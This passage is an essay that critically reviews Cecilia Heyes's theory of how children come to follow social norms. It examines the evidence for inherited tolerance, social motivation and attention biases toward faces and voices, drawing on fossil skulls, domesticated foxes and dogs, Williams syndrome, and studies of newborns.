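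Some findings don't fit easily with the order of events in the model. *I Should but I Won't* reports that young children say they ought to share equally and then keep more for themselves, so at least in this case commentary comes before compliance. Heyes could answer that children can win approval by saying the right thing without giving up any stickers or sweets. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* found that children aged three and a half conformed more often when someone stated a norm than when someone stated a preference. They may have understood the difference, or they may have learned that disapproval or punishment usually follows words like "supposed to". The study can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because its norms and preferences were worded differently in several ways.

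The transition from implicit to explicit normativity is the least developed part of the model. Heyes conceded in her reply to commentators that her account needs much more detail on how hearing normative language produces normative thought. Germar and Mojzisch urged her to drop the division into two systems. She kept it, arguing that a theory of development ought to try to explain such a transition.

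She was more receptive to Knobe's suggestion that people may have a single kind of mental representation that mixes how things are with how they ought to be. If so, she would expect to find it in other animals too, as part of implicit normativity. Cultural learning would then give humans the ability to distinguish the two. On this version, a young child who seems to confuse "common" with "right" has not yet learned to separate them.

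### The missing feeling of obligation

Jonathan Birch and Jordan Theriault objected in their commentaries that this account includes far too little about feeling. People who think they ought to do something often feel a pressure to do it that seems different from wanting to do it or fearing the consequences. A theory could correctly predict that the girl will stand and still leave out her sense that she has to.

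Heyes agreed that she had neglected the feeling of obligation, explaining that she studies thinking more than feeling and that Sripada and Stich had not made it central either. But she did not accept that explaining this feeling is as important for norm psychology as explaining behaviour. Researchers find complex feelings hard to study even in adults, and much harder in infants and animals. She also doubted that the feeling is special. When she imagined the kind of case Birch had in mind, she felt only a general sense of conflict, like the one she gets when she cannot decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket. She allowed that careful experiments might show her experience to be unusual.

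This is reasonable advice about measurement, but the feeling matters to her own account of behaviour. Guilt was the best explanation of why people follow norms after rewards stop, and it works only if something makes a person feel pressure from other people's expectations. General learning might create that pressure, because a child who stays seated can no longer predict what her grandmother will do, and unpredictability is unpleasant. But few people feel they are doing wrong when they plan a surprise party, which also defeats people's expectations.

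Some researchers have looked for behavioural signs of obligation in young children. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review, describes a study by Vasil and Tomasello in which three- and four-year-olds drew pictures with a puppet that repeatedly described the activity as something either "we" or "you" were doing. After hearing "we", four-year-olds were more reluctant to leave for a more enjoyable game, and three-year-olds were more likely to announce that they were leaving. Children who heard "we" did not help or share more than those who heard "you". A later study with two- and three-year-olds gave mixed results, which the review describes as inconclusive. Observers can count how often children announce that they are leaving, so experiments can address the subject. But these announcements are weak evidence of a special feeling of obligation, because a child who has learned that people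 complain when she wanders off might make one without feeling bound to stay.

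## Heightened social motivation and tolerance

Heyes's account of early compliance relies heavily on two changes to temperament that she includes in the start-up kit, heightened social motivation and heightened tolerance. Social motivation concerns what a person wants from others. A toddler who did not care about smiles, for example, would have little reason to stand up for visitors. Tolerance is easy to confuse with social motivation because both make people friendlier, but it concerns what a person holds back from doing to others.

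A four-year-old sits at a table with another child and a plate of biscuits. She lets him sit beside her and take one without hitting him, which shows tolerance. She holds up her drawing until he looks at it, which shows social motivation. If she gets upset when he drops his biscuit and cries, she also has sympathy. If she waits for permission to eat even when she is alone in the room, she may want to follow the rule for its own sake. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* explains that rewards and punishments affect this kind of motive less than the motive to follow rules a person has not internalized.

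Heyes includes only tolerance and social motivation in the kit, and a child could have plenty of both without the other two. For instance, a child who strongly wants approval has a reason to mock others if mockery gets laughs.

The two inherited traits would also help learning in different ways, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the learning rule for the child who stands up for visitors, stronger social motivation increases the reward r. If a smile is worth 2 instead of 1, the first smile raises her expected reward to 0.4 instead of 0.2. Greater tolerance does not change r but lets more adults and children come near her, so she has more chances to learn.

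### Skulls and aggression

Some of Heyes's evidence for tolerance comes from fossils. In *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (2014), Robert Cieri and colleagues compared human skulls from different periods and found that brow ridges had shrunk and upper faces had shortened. According to Duke Today's *Society Bloomed With Gentler Personalities and More Feminine Faces* (2014), they studied 13 skulls more than 80,000 years old, 41 that were 10,000 to 38,000 years old, and 1,367 from the twentieth century.

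Cieri and colleagues measured only the shapes of the brow and face. Because testosterone affects how these grow, they inferred that its action had weakened. Because testosterone also affects aggression, they inferred that people had become more tolerant. They could not tell from bones whether people had less of the hormone or fewer receptors for it. Faces may also have shrunk for other reasons. The anthropologist Franz Boas suggested long ago that soft, processed food and a more protected life had helped to shorten the faces of humans and domestic animals.

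The dates are another difficulty. Cieri and colleagues connected the change with the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago, but they had no skulls from between 80,000 and 38,000 years ago, so they could not show when in that gap faces changed. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, points out that faces kept becoming more lightly built afterwards, and some of these changes seem to have sped up over the past 12,000 years or so. If face shape tracks tolerance, much of the increase in tolerance came when people already lived in societies full of norms.

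Evidence about behavior would be more direct. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham cites a study in which fights between two individuals were a hundred to a thousand times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. But human adults have grown up with rules against hitting people and with others who enforce them, so the comparison cannot show how much of their restraint they inherited.

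Wrangham thinks the more important comparison is with earlier humans. Neanderthals had much heavier faces than modern humans, so if a heavy face goes with a violent temper, they should have more injuries. In one comparison of fossils, about 5 percent of each species had skull injuries. This is weak evidence that the two species were equally peaceful, because there were only 21 injured specimens and people also hurt their heads in accidents, but it doesn't support the idea that Neanderthals fought more.

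The claim that humans are less aggressive also needs qualifying. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, distinguish reactive aggression, which is a heated response to a threat or annoyance, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Humans show less reactive aggression than other primates but more proactive aggression. Reactive aggression matters more for a child's education, since a toddler who grabs an adult's tools needs the adult not to lash out.

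### The argument from tame animals

Much of the support for inferring temperament from faces comes from domesticated animals. Many of them are calmer than their wild relatives and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and patchier coats. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans went through a similar process without a breeder, because aggressive individuals left fewer descendants.

The best-known evidence is an experiment on silver foxes that Dmitri Belyaev, Lyudmila Trut and their colleagues began in Novosibirsk in 1959. They put a gloved hand into each cub's cage, watched how the cub reacted, and bred from roughly the tamest tenth of every generation. They did not train the foxes, so any change across generations was likely to be inherited. Within several generations, some foxes sought out human contact, whereas most of the original animals had responded with fear or aggression.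 The tame foxes had less active stress-hormone systems and more serotonin, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. They also developed shorter snouts, floppy ears and curly tails.

This is good evidence that selection can quickly change an existing temperament without building a new mental mechanism, which is the kind of change Heyes proposes. However, farmers had already bred the foxes in captivity for about 50 years, so they were not completely wild at the start, and a few were already calm and curious.

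The experiment gives less support for inferring temperament from anatomy. The researchers also bred foxes for fear and aggression, and some of those foxes developed white spots and altered stress hormones too. If selection in either direction can produce the same outward signs, those signs do not show that an animal became tame.

Bonobos are a more helpful comparison for the hypothesis. They are more tolerant than chimpanzees and have almost no brow ridge, and their males lack the steep rise in testosterone that male chimpanzees have at puberty. Brian Hare, who worked on the skull study, has argued that bonobos domesticated themselves. The hypothesis predicts this match between face, hormones and behavior, but the evidence comes from one pair of species that differ in many other ways.

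Critics doubt that there is a single package of domestication traits. As McCall recounts, Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers had defined the package so vaguely that there was little reason to believe in it. None of the proposed traits appears in every domesticated species. In *Evaluating the self‐domestication hypothesis of human evolution*, Sánchez-Villagra and van Schaik add that biologists have too little data on how fast these traits evolve and how much they vary to compare humans meaningfully with domestic animals. Wrangham defends the hypothesis but concedes, in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, that human faces could have changed through a series of adaptations unrelated to aggression. Reduced aggression could also be older than our species.

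Even supporters disagree about what made humans more tolerant. Wrangham suggests that language let weaker members of a group plot together and kill men who bullied them. If so, something close to norm enforcement came before the increase in tolerance and helped produce it. Heyes could accept this, because her account requires only that the resulting genetic change be modest. But tolerance would then be partly a product of norms as well as a precondition for learning them.

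McCall objects that researchers cannot date the beginning of language well enough to test Wrangham's idea. He looks instead at competition between men for wives. He found that population density influenced mating systems among recent hunter-gatherers far more than any other factor he examined, and he proposes that changes in density altered how much men gained by fighting.

Shilton and colleagues reject the comparison with domestication. Dogs' brains average about 100 cubic centimetres, compared with 140 for wolves, whereas human brains grew through most of the history of our genus and shrank, by about a tenth, only in the last 10,000 years. Shilton and colleagues think humans evolved better control over their emotions, which allows people to hold back, moderate or summon anger to suit the situation and local norms.

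An uncle who stays calm when a child spills soup on him may feel little anger, or he may feel plenty and control it. Heyes's kit could include weak anger as a change in temperament, or good control as part of executive functions, though people learn some of that control from one another. The fossil evidence cannot distinguish between the two, so it leaves open whether humans needed any inherited change in tolerance beyond better self-control.

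### Babies who control a sound

The case for stronger social motivation is even weaker. Heyes suggests that humans have an exaggerated inborn tendency to enjoy events that their own actions predict or control. Such events usually come from people, because people respond to a baby's actions, such as cooing, more often than objects do. In her 2023 article, she cites a single experimental paper to support the claim that humans are more sensitive to social rewards.

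In *High-amplitude sucking and newborns*, Floccia, Christophe and Bertoncini (1997) asked whether newborns can learn that sucking on a dummy produces a sound. In the first experiment, newborns whose sucking triggered speech sounds did not differ significantly from newborns who heard nothing, though two-month-olds had done so in earlier work. In the second, the researchers changed the sound partway through. Babies who controlled the sounds then sucked faster, but babies who heard them regardless of what they did had no such increase. In the third, the researchers found that babies would suck to hear varied speech sounds.

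Together these results suggest that newborns can learn to act in order to hear a sound, but they do not show that the babies valued the sound because it was social. The babies may have liked variety, or having an effect on something, and might have sucked as eagerly for changing musical notes. The results also cannot show that the human tendency is exaggerated, because the researchers compared sounds that babies controlled with sounds they did not, rather than humans with apes.

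These gaps leave it unclear what the kit contains. Babies might inherit a liking for smiles and voices themselves, or a general liking for things that respond to them, which would lead them to become attached to people because people respond most. A well-designed toy could compete with a parent much better in the second case than in the first. To test this, researchers could let human and chimpanzee infants control either a voice of their own species or a mechanical noise. If human infants worked harder than chimpanzees only for the voice, that would support an increase in social reward. If they worked harder for both, they would seem to value control more in general.

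Heyes also suggests that increased activity of oxytocin, a signalling molecule involved in bonding, may have made humans more socially motivated and tolerant. Her evidence is that genetic evolution has adjusted oxytocin in many ways over 700 million years. This makes another adjustment in humans plausible but does not show that one happened.

Comparisons with apes also leave open whether an average baby finds a smile more rewarding than an average young chimpanzee does. Shilton and colleagues report that the oxytocin receptor gene varies between people at places where it does not vary in chimpanzees or bonobos, and that some of this human variation is associated with differences in social behavior and empathy. Chimpanzees have five variants of their own, whose effects are unknown. Differences among people in this gene do not establish how people differ from chimpanzees on average.

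### Williams syndrome and friendly dogs

Genetics offers better evidence that a small change can make an individual more sociable. People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of a stretch of about 30 genes on chromosome 7. As *Did Dog Domestication Contribute to Language Evolution?* describes, they usually have intellectual disability, trouble with spatial tasks, heart disease and distinctive faces, but their sociability, musical abilities and language are relatively strong. Many are exceptionally friendly. People with an extra copy of the same stretch tend to have the opposite social profile, with features of autism.

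One gene in this stretch, GTF2I, seems especially important for sociability. A few patients have lost the rest of the stretch but kept both copies of GTF2I. According to *The sociability spectrum*, these patients have the spatial difficulties and facial features but are not unusually sociable. Sociability can therefore change separately from several other effects of the same deletion.

Friendly dogs have unusual DNA in the corresponding region. Researchers who compared dogs of 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves found one of the largest genetic differences there. *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (2017) then associated variants in the region with how strongly dogs and wolves sought human company. It concludes that selection may have acted on a few linked genes with large effects, allowing dogs to diverge from wolves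 quickly. Some of the variants are short pieces of DNA that inserted themselves into the chromosome, and animals with more copies show more interest in people, as *Coyotes in New York City Carry Variable Genomic Dog Ancestry* reports. The insertions are not noticeably more common in any one breed.

A few genes may strongly affect dogs' friendliness toward humans, but temperament as a whole depends on many. *GWAS for behavioral traits in golden retrievers* (Alex, Gennotte and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires on more than 1,000 golden retrievers and found 12 places in the genome with clear associations with behavior. *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog* (Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues) linked boldness to regions of dog chromosome 1, whereas the Williams region is on chromosome 6.

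These findings support Heyes's claim that genes can increase or decrease social motivation without creating a new mental faculty. They do not show that genes increased it in human evolution. Williams syndrome also disrupts many other things, so it cannot show what greater sociability alone would do for a child with ordinary learning ability.

#### A gene for the face

In *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019) tried to connect this region with human evolution. They studied BAZ1B, another gene in the region, in neural crest cells, which help form an embryo's face and parts of its hormone system. They grew 11 sets of these cells, four from people with Williams syndrome, three from people with the extra copy and four from people with neither. They then reduced BAZ1B's activity by about 40 or 70 percent.

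Zanella and colleagues found that altering the activity of the gene BAZ1B changed how cells moved and affected the activity of hundreds of other genes. They then compared modern human DNA with that of Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. Changes found only in modern humans were unusually common in the DNA that regulates BAZ1B and the genes it affects. The researchers called this result the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis.

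The experiment supports a role for BAZ1B in shaping the modern face. Cells in a dish have no social behavior, however, so inferring friendliness from facial shape depends on the association between the two in Williams syndrome. The patients who kept both copies of GTF2I weaken that association, because they had lost a copy of BAZ1B with the rest of the stretch and had the facial features without the extra sociability. Human faces could likewise have changed through genes that don't affect sociability, which also weakens the argument from fossil skulls.

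Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2019), in *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, offer another kind of support, from gene expression. They describe people with the syndrome as "hyper-domesticated" and find that genes involved in domestication and in the neural crest are expressed abnormally in their blood. But the deletion that causes the syndrome affects so many processes that this overlap cannot show which genes make people friendly, or whether the same genes changed in our ancestors.

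### What sociability does for a dog

Dogs are a hard case for the view that social motivation produces norm-following. They are eager for human company and grow up in human homes, and people reward and scold them every day.

Dogs' sociability seems to bring several abilities that would help a learner. *The Australian dingo* describes experiments in which dogs and wolves faced an unsolvable task with a person nearby. The dogs exchanged long looks with the person, but the wolves did not. Dogs are also better than wolves at interpreting human gestures. Dingoes, whose ancestors shared dogs' early history of domestication, start eye contact with people but hold it for less time than dogs do. These differences fit the idea that selection made human attention more attractive in stages, though upbringing may explain some of them.

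A dog can also comply with a norm, on Heyes's definition, if it learns to stay off the sofa because its owners praise it for lying on the floor and scold it for climbing up. It could enforce the norm, as Heyes's vervet monkeys might, by growling at a new puppy on the sofa until the puppy stayed off. But wanting attention would not give either dog the language it would need for commentary.

Greater sociability toward people does not make dogs better at working together. Shilton and colleagues note that dogs find it harder than wolves to cooperate with their own kind. Dogs are, however, better than wolves at restraining themselves around humans and at waiting for a better reward. An account of the kit therefore has to specify whose attention is rewarding as well as how rewarding it is. Human children need to value the attention of the people whose norms they are learning.

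Dogs' failure to develop anything like human morality does not refute Heyes, because she never claimed that social motivation was enough, and dogs fall short on much of the rest of her kit. But this answer gives motivation a limited role. Motivation can make a learner attend to people and work for their approval, but other parts of the kit, or things missing from it, have to account for why a child goes on to correct her playmates and explain the rules to them.

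### Whether babies learn to like people

Some neuroscientists question whether babies need an inherited preference for company. They start from allostasis, the process by which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them. A newborn relies on a caregiver for most of this, because she cannot find food or move somewhere warmer and struggles to calm down alone.

On this proposal, relief from hunger, cold or distress rewards the baby at first. Her father's face, voice and smell repeatedly come with that relief, and so become rewarding themselves. Heyes uses the same process, conditioned reinforcement, to explain how a child comes to enjoy standing up, but the rival proposal places it much earlier. Evolution would only have had to make babies helpless, because general learning would then make their caregivers rewarding. The kit would be even smaller than the one Heyes describes.

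Supporters cite three kinds of evidence. First, the brain networks that adults use in social situations overlap with those that regulate the body. Second, these networks are not yet connected in newborns as they are in adults, and the main parts of one of them do not synchronise until about six months of age. Third, early care has lasting effects. Some female rats lick and tend their pups much more than others do, and female pups born to less attentive mothers but raised by attentive ones become attentive mothers themselves.

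The rat experiments are the strongest of these because moving the pups separates the effect of care from that of the birth mother's genes. They show that upbringing can change social behavior, but not that pups start with no interest in company. The brain evidence is weaker. The same networks take part in many kinds of thinking, so an overlap is unsurprising, and a newborn could find a voice pleasant without having an adult's brain connections.

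The proposal also doesn't easily explain why humans differ from other apes, since all mammals, including chimpanzees, depend on a caregiver at birth. Supporters could argue that human infants have more chances to learn that people bring relief, because they stay dependent for longer and more people often look after them. This is plausible, but these extra chances would have to account for the whole difference in social motivation, if there is one.

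Williams syndrome is a further problem for a purely learned account. Children with the syndrome presumably receive much the same feeding and comfort as their siblings, yet they often become far more sociable. Genes must therefore affect how much people come to value company, even if everyone has to learn to value it. They might do so without making smiles rewarding from birth, either by making relief from hunger or distress feel better or by helping the child learn faster who provides it.

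The experiment in which newborns sucked to hear speech sounds does not settle which of the two views is right, because the babies may have been sucking for variety or control. Researchers could learn more from households where one adult does most of the feeding, warming and settling while another mainly plays with the baby from across a blanket. If babies come to value the first adult's smiles much more, that would favor the view that they learn to value smiles through bodily care. If the second adult's smiles are just as rewarding from the earliest weeks, babies probably find something in the exchange itself rewarding, though that could still be the pleasure of getting a response.

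## Attention biases toward faces and voices

Heyes includes two inherited attention biases in the start-up kit because a child cannot learn from a smile she does not notice. These biases make newborns attend to faces and voices more than to most other things. Social motivation and tolerance make smiles more valuable and more frequent for the girl who stands up for visitors, and biased attention makes her more likely to see them.

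In her précis, Heyes writes that newborns turn their heads for longer to track three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth than the same blobs upside down. They also suck harder on a dummy to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch. She adds that other primates have no such preferences at birth. For the biases to be small genetic changes in humans, babies must have them without learning them, and other animals must lack them or have weaker ones. It also matters whether babies are drawn to faces and voices themselves or to something simpler that faces and voices contain.

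### Following a paper face

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow two scrambled versions or a blank outline. Morton and Johnson (1991) say in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* that psychologists largely ignored the result. One probable reason is that other experiments had found no preference for faces in one-month-olds, which makes little sense if the preference grows steadily from birth.

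Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies in their first hour of life (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991). An experimenter held each baby on her lap and slowly moved head-shaped boards in an arc, without knowing which pattern was on the front. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank board through 21. Adding features to the board increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face increased it by another 8.

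A further experiment, with 41 newborns, came closer to the comparison Heyes describes. It used a drawn face, a face with misplaced features, three dark squares placed like eyes and a mouth, and the same squares upside down. The babies' eyes followed the drawn face farther than the misplaced features or the inverted squares. But they did not follow the upright squares reliably farther than the inverted ones, and their head turns did not differ between patterns. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a preference for a drawn face than of a preference for a triangle of blobs.

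Other results make the simpler preference plausible. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, reports that newborns looked nearly twice as long at three elements arranged like a face as at the same elements arranged differently. *Face Perception During Early Infancy* describes tests with three pairs of patterns, in which newborns' choices depended on how visible a pattern was and how much it resembled a face.

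For voices, Heyes relies on a 2007 experiment by Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker. Newborns sucked harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds that matched it in pitch and mixture of frequencies. The babies controlled both kinds of sound, so a liking for control would have made them suck equally hard for either. This makes the experiment better evidence of an interest in voices than Floccia and colleagues' sucking experiments.

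### Whether babies learn the biases

An hour is long enough to see several faces, so babies could conceivably have learned to prefer them before the tests began. Morton and Johnson give several reasons to doubt this. The delivery staff and experimenters in the 1975 study wore partial face masks. If babies learned the preference from the faces around them, it should also be stronger in older babies. It was slightly weaker in the older of the 41 newborns, though this could have been chance, and clearly weaker in the older of 20 babies tested on their second day.

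Vincent Reid and colleagues tried to rule out such learning in 2017 by testing 39 fetuses about six weeks before they were due. They shone three dots of light through the mother's abdomen and watched the fetus by ultrasound. The fetuses turned their heads more often toward an upright triangle of dots than toward an inverted one. Anne Scheel and colleagues replied in the same journal that the study had substantial problems in its method and analysis. Skin, muscle and fluid scatter light, so it is hard to know whether a fetus saw three separate dots or a reddish blur. It is safer not to rely on this study as evidence for an unlearned preference.

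#### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Researchers can control what a monkey sees for much longer than what a baby sees. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that he had raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces; their keepers wore masks. When the monkeys finally saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individual faces apart in both species. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they became much worse at telling apart faces of the other.

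Michael Arcaro and colleagues also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and in 2017 they reported nearly the opposite result. Ordinary monkeys looked mostly at the faces in pictures, but the deprived monkeys did not. The deprived monkeys also did not develop the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces, although they developed patches for other things, such as hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate.

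An inherited bias that fades unless a young animal sees real faces could explain why Arcaro's monkeys had no preference for them. But it makes Sugita's result harder to explain, because some of his monkeys still preferred faces after two years without seeing any. Both experiments used few animals. Together they show that experience strongly shapes how a monkey sees faces, but they don't settle whether a monkey is born with a preference for them.

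#### Chicks and tortoises

Chicks offer a cleaner test than human newborns because an experimenter can test a chick before it has seen any face. Most newborns have had several hours of visual experience before anyone tests them, as Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* reports that newly hatched chicks, and chicks raised in the dark, prefer simple face-like figures and even photographs of human faces. Tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns, according to *Face detection mechanisms*.

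These animals cannot have learned the preference from faces, so genes can evidently build a brain that has it. This does not prove that human babies inherit it too, but they have a similar preference within minutes of birth, and it doesn't grow with exposure. Inheritance explains this much better than extremely fast learning does.

#### Hearing before birth

The case for an unlearned interest in voices is weaker. A fetus can hear for roughly the last third of pregnancy, and its mother's voice reaches it every day. Newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, which suggests they have already learned something about how she sounds. They could have learned to prefer speech in general at the same time.

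Heyes's account suggests how babies might come to prefer speech without an inherited bias toward it. If conditioned reinforcement can make a caregiver's voice pleasant after birth, familiarity alone might make it attractive before birth. Matching the synthetic sounds to speech in pitch does not rule this out, because those sounds were still unfamiliar. Researchers cannot ethically keep a fetus in silence, but they could compare hearing babies whose mothers speak with hearing babies whose mothers communicate only by sign language. If both groups sucked equally hard to hear speech, prenatal learning would be a less likely explanation, though the second group would still have heard other people talking.

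### Top-heavy patterns and monkey calls

Newborns can make out large, high-contrast shapes, such as a hairline or dark areas around the eyes, but little fine detail. A face might attract them only because it is easy to see.

Morton and Johnson describe a 1987 experiment in which Kathleen Kleiner tested this idea with 48 newborns. Any picture can be broken into overlapping stripes of different widths. The strengths of the stripes determine how easily a newborn can see the picture, and their positions determine what it depicts. Kleiner combined the stripe strengths of a drawn face with the stripe positions of a lattice, which produced a picture that was as visible as the face but did not look like one.

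Babies preferred a picture with the stripe strengths of a face and the stripe positions of a lattice over an ordinary lattice, so visibility accounts for part of the attraction. The arrangement of features also mattered, because babies spent 69 percent of their looking time on the drawn face when it was paired with that picture. Arrangement did not matter when the picture was hard to see. Babies had no preference between the lattice and a picture with the stripe positions of a face but the stripe strengths of a lattice.

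Newborns do not always prefer faces. Morton, Bartrip and Johnson found that newborns turned toward a checkerboard designed for their eyesight far more than toward a drawn face. In *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, 15 newborns watched films of people playing peek-a-boo and of turning cogs and pistons. They looked at the people for about as long as at the machinery, an average of 8.9 seconds compared with 8.5.

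Some psychologists think newborns prefer faces because faces are top-heavy, with more in the upper half than in the lower half. Newborns like other top-heavy patterns too. In some experiments, they preferred a non-face pattern in the upper part of an outline to a face-like pattern in the lower part. The review *Face perception and processing in early infancy* treats it as unsettled whether the preference for faces comes from a specific detector or from general preferences of this kind.

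A liking for top-heavy patterns would not easily explain all of newborns' preferences among faces. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones, and faces that look at them to faces that look away. These findings suggest some sensitivity to eyes, although open eyes also have more contrast. By three months, babies still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy shapes.

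The evidence on voices is similar. In 2010, Vouloumanos, Werker and two colleagues played 30 newborns nonsense speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds. The newborns liked the monkey calls as much as the speech, and both more than the synthetic sounds. Three-month-olds preferred speech to monkey calls. The newborns had never heard a monkey, so familiarity with the exact sounds cannot explain why they liked the calls. They might have inherited an interest in a wide class of animal calls, or learned about voices in the womb and found the monkey calls similar enough.

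Heyes's account could still hold even if the biases are this crude. In an ordinary home, nearly everything that shows a baby a top-heavy pattern up close and makes animal sounds is a person. Morton and Johnson make the same point about their proposed face detector, which needs only enough information to distinguish a parent from the other things a baby commonly sees. A baby drawn to people by a simple pattern can then learn much more about them.

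However, a crude bias affects what counts as part of the kit. If natural selection shaped the visual system to find faces, the bias is a small social adaptation, as Heyes supposes. If top-heavy patterns simply suit an immature visual system, babies look at faces by a lucky accident, and the kit has one fewer item. A crude bias would also work only in the right surroundings. A baby who spent her days with a checkerboard mobile and a talking toy might give them much of the attention she would otherwise give her parents.

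### Whether the biases are human

Findings in chicks and tortoises challenge Heyes's statement that humans differ from other primates in having inborn preferences for faces. If birds, reptiles and humans all have such a preference at birth, their common ancestors probably had it too, and it would be surprising if monkeys and apes had lost it. Sugita's findings in monkeys suggest that they had not. The preference could also have evolved several times, since many young animals benefit from finding a parent, but this explanation fits tortoises poorly because they get no parental care.

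Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara noted in their commentary on the précis that Heyes's own book describes the face preference as widespread among vertebrates. The précis is not quite consistent either, since it says that other primates lack the preferences but elsewhere says only that genetic evolution "enhanced our attentional biases towards other agents".

The weaker wording is easier to defend and fits Heyes's idea of "Small Ordinary" changes. But it needs evidence that human newborns attend to faces more strongly than newborn apes do, and the studies of chicks, tortoises and deprived monkeys were not designed to measure that. Heyes needs the same kind of comparison for voices. Human newborns' interest in monkey calls makes it likely that the underlying preference is old, but does not show whether newborn monkeys have it.

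If human babies were no more attracted to faces than baby chimpanzees are, the bias would still help a child learn norms, just as good eyesight does, but it could not help explain why humans have elaborate norms and chimpanzees do not. Social motivation, tolerance and general learning would have to explain the whole difference.

### A response that fades within days

Iannetti and Vallortigara's main objection concerned what happens to the bias after birth. They cited a 2019 study by Marco Buiatti and colleagues, who used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in babies one to four days old while the babies saw simple face-like patterns. Upright patterns produced a stronger response than inverted ones, in a network that largely overlaps with the areas adults use to process faces. The response was weaker in the older babies.

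Iannetti and Vallortigara argued that if babies learned to recognise faces from scratch, their response to a triangle of blobs should have grown, rather than declined, as they saw more faces. To explain the decline, they compared the triangles to supernormal stimuli, which are artificial objects that trigger an instinct more strongly than natural ones do. On their view, the newborn brain is genetically tuned to a bare triangle of blobs. As the baby sees real faces, the same inherited mechanism adjusts to them and gradually stops responding to triangles.

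They thought such a mechanism has to be imprecise at first. A chick cannot know in advance exactly what its mother will look like, and one that ignored her whenever she looked slightly different might die. So newly hatched chicks are as attracted to the face of a polecat, which eats chickens, as to a hen's.

Heyes replied that she at first saw no conflict, because she had herself proposed an inborn preference for upright faces. She concluded that the two sides meant different things by "bias". Iannetti and Vallortigara identified the bias with a particular brain response, so for them the bias was gone when that response faded. Heyes used the word for whatever makes newborns attend more to face-like things. A bias in this sense can be the foundation for later skills even if the brain produces it differently a week later.

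Her reply is convincing, though limited. The babies' declining response to a cartoon doesn't show that they were losing interest in their parents. Babies also keep turning to follow faces after the first few days. Johnson and colleagues sat older babies on an adult's lap in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to turn to keep a picture in view. Babies of about five weeks turned farther for a face than for three other patterns, but babies of 10 and 19 weeks did not. When the researchers divided the youngest group by age, they found the preference only in babies under about 30 days.

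A bias can also have lasting effects after it disappears, which is the central idea of the theory Morton and Johnson built on these results. They proposed that a mechanism called CONSPEC contains rough information about the structure of a face and turns a newborn toward anything that fits. A separate mechanism, CONLERN, learns what particular faces look like. CONLERN might be an ordinary learning process that becomes expert in faces only because CONSPEC keeps turning the infant toward them. As the cortex matures in the second or third month, it inhibits the older pathway that CONSPEC depends on.

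The theory explains why one-month-old babies still turn toward a face at the edge of their vision but do not look longer at one directly in front of them. Turning depends on CONSPEC, and looking longer depends on CONLERN, which has not yet learned enough. By ten weeks, babies do look longer at a drawn face. By 19 weeks, they find a motionless drawing dull and look at it less than at scrambled versions, but they prefer it again if its features move.

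Some evidence suggests that the early mechanism never disappears. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* discusses the possibility that it still helps adults notice faces quickly. If it does, the fading response in newborns is even weaker evidence about whether the bias can support later skills.

#### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides accept that babies inherit a tendency to turn toward faces. In her reply, Heyes placed this bias near the instinct end of her scale from instincts to gadgets. Iannetti and Vallortigara said that without it, babies would have neither the time nor the opportunity to build a full representation of faces through general learning. Heyes attributes the learning that follows to general processes, while Iannetti and Vallortigara attribute it partly to dedicated ones.

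Some findings in adults favour Heyes, because they suggest that long practice may produce some of the features that make face recognition look special. People are especially bad at recognising upside-down faces, which many psychologists took as a sign of a special mechanism. Dog-show judges with at least ten years' experience have similar trouble with upside-down dogs, but only of breeds they know well. We can infer little from this about the first weeks of life, when learning has to start. Evidence from that period is scarce, and *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier research on whether such young babies' brains respond selectively to faces.

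A fairer test would compare how fast babies learn about faces and about another kind of object that they see equally often and find equally rewarding. If they learned about faces much faster, attention alone probably wouldn't explain the difference.

### From faces to gaze-following

To learn most of what people could teach her, a baby has to look where they look as well as at their faces. When the Victorian girl's grandmother frowns, the girl can connect the frown with her brother, who is still sitting in his chair, only if she notices that her grandmother is looking at him.

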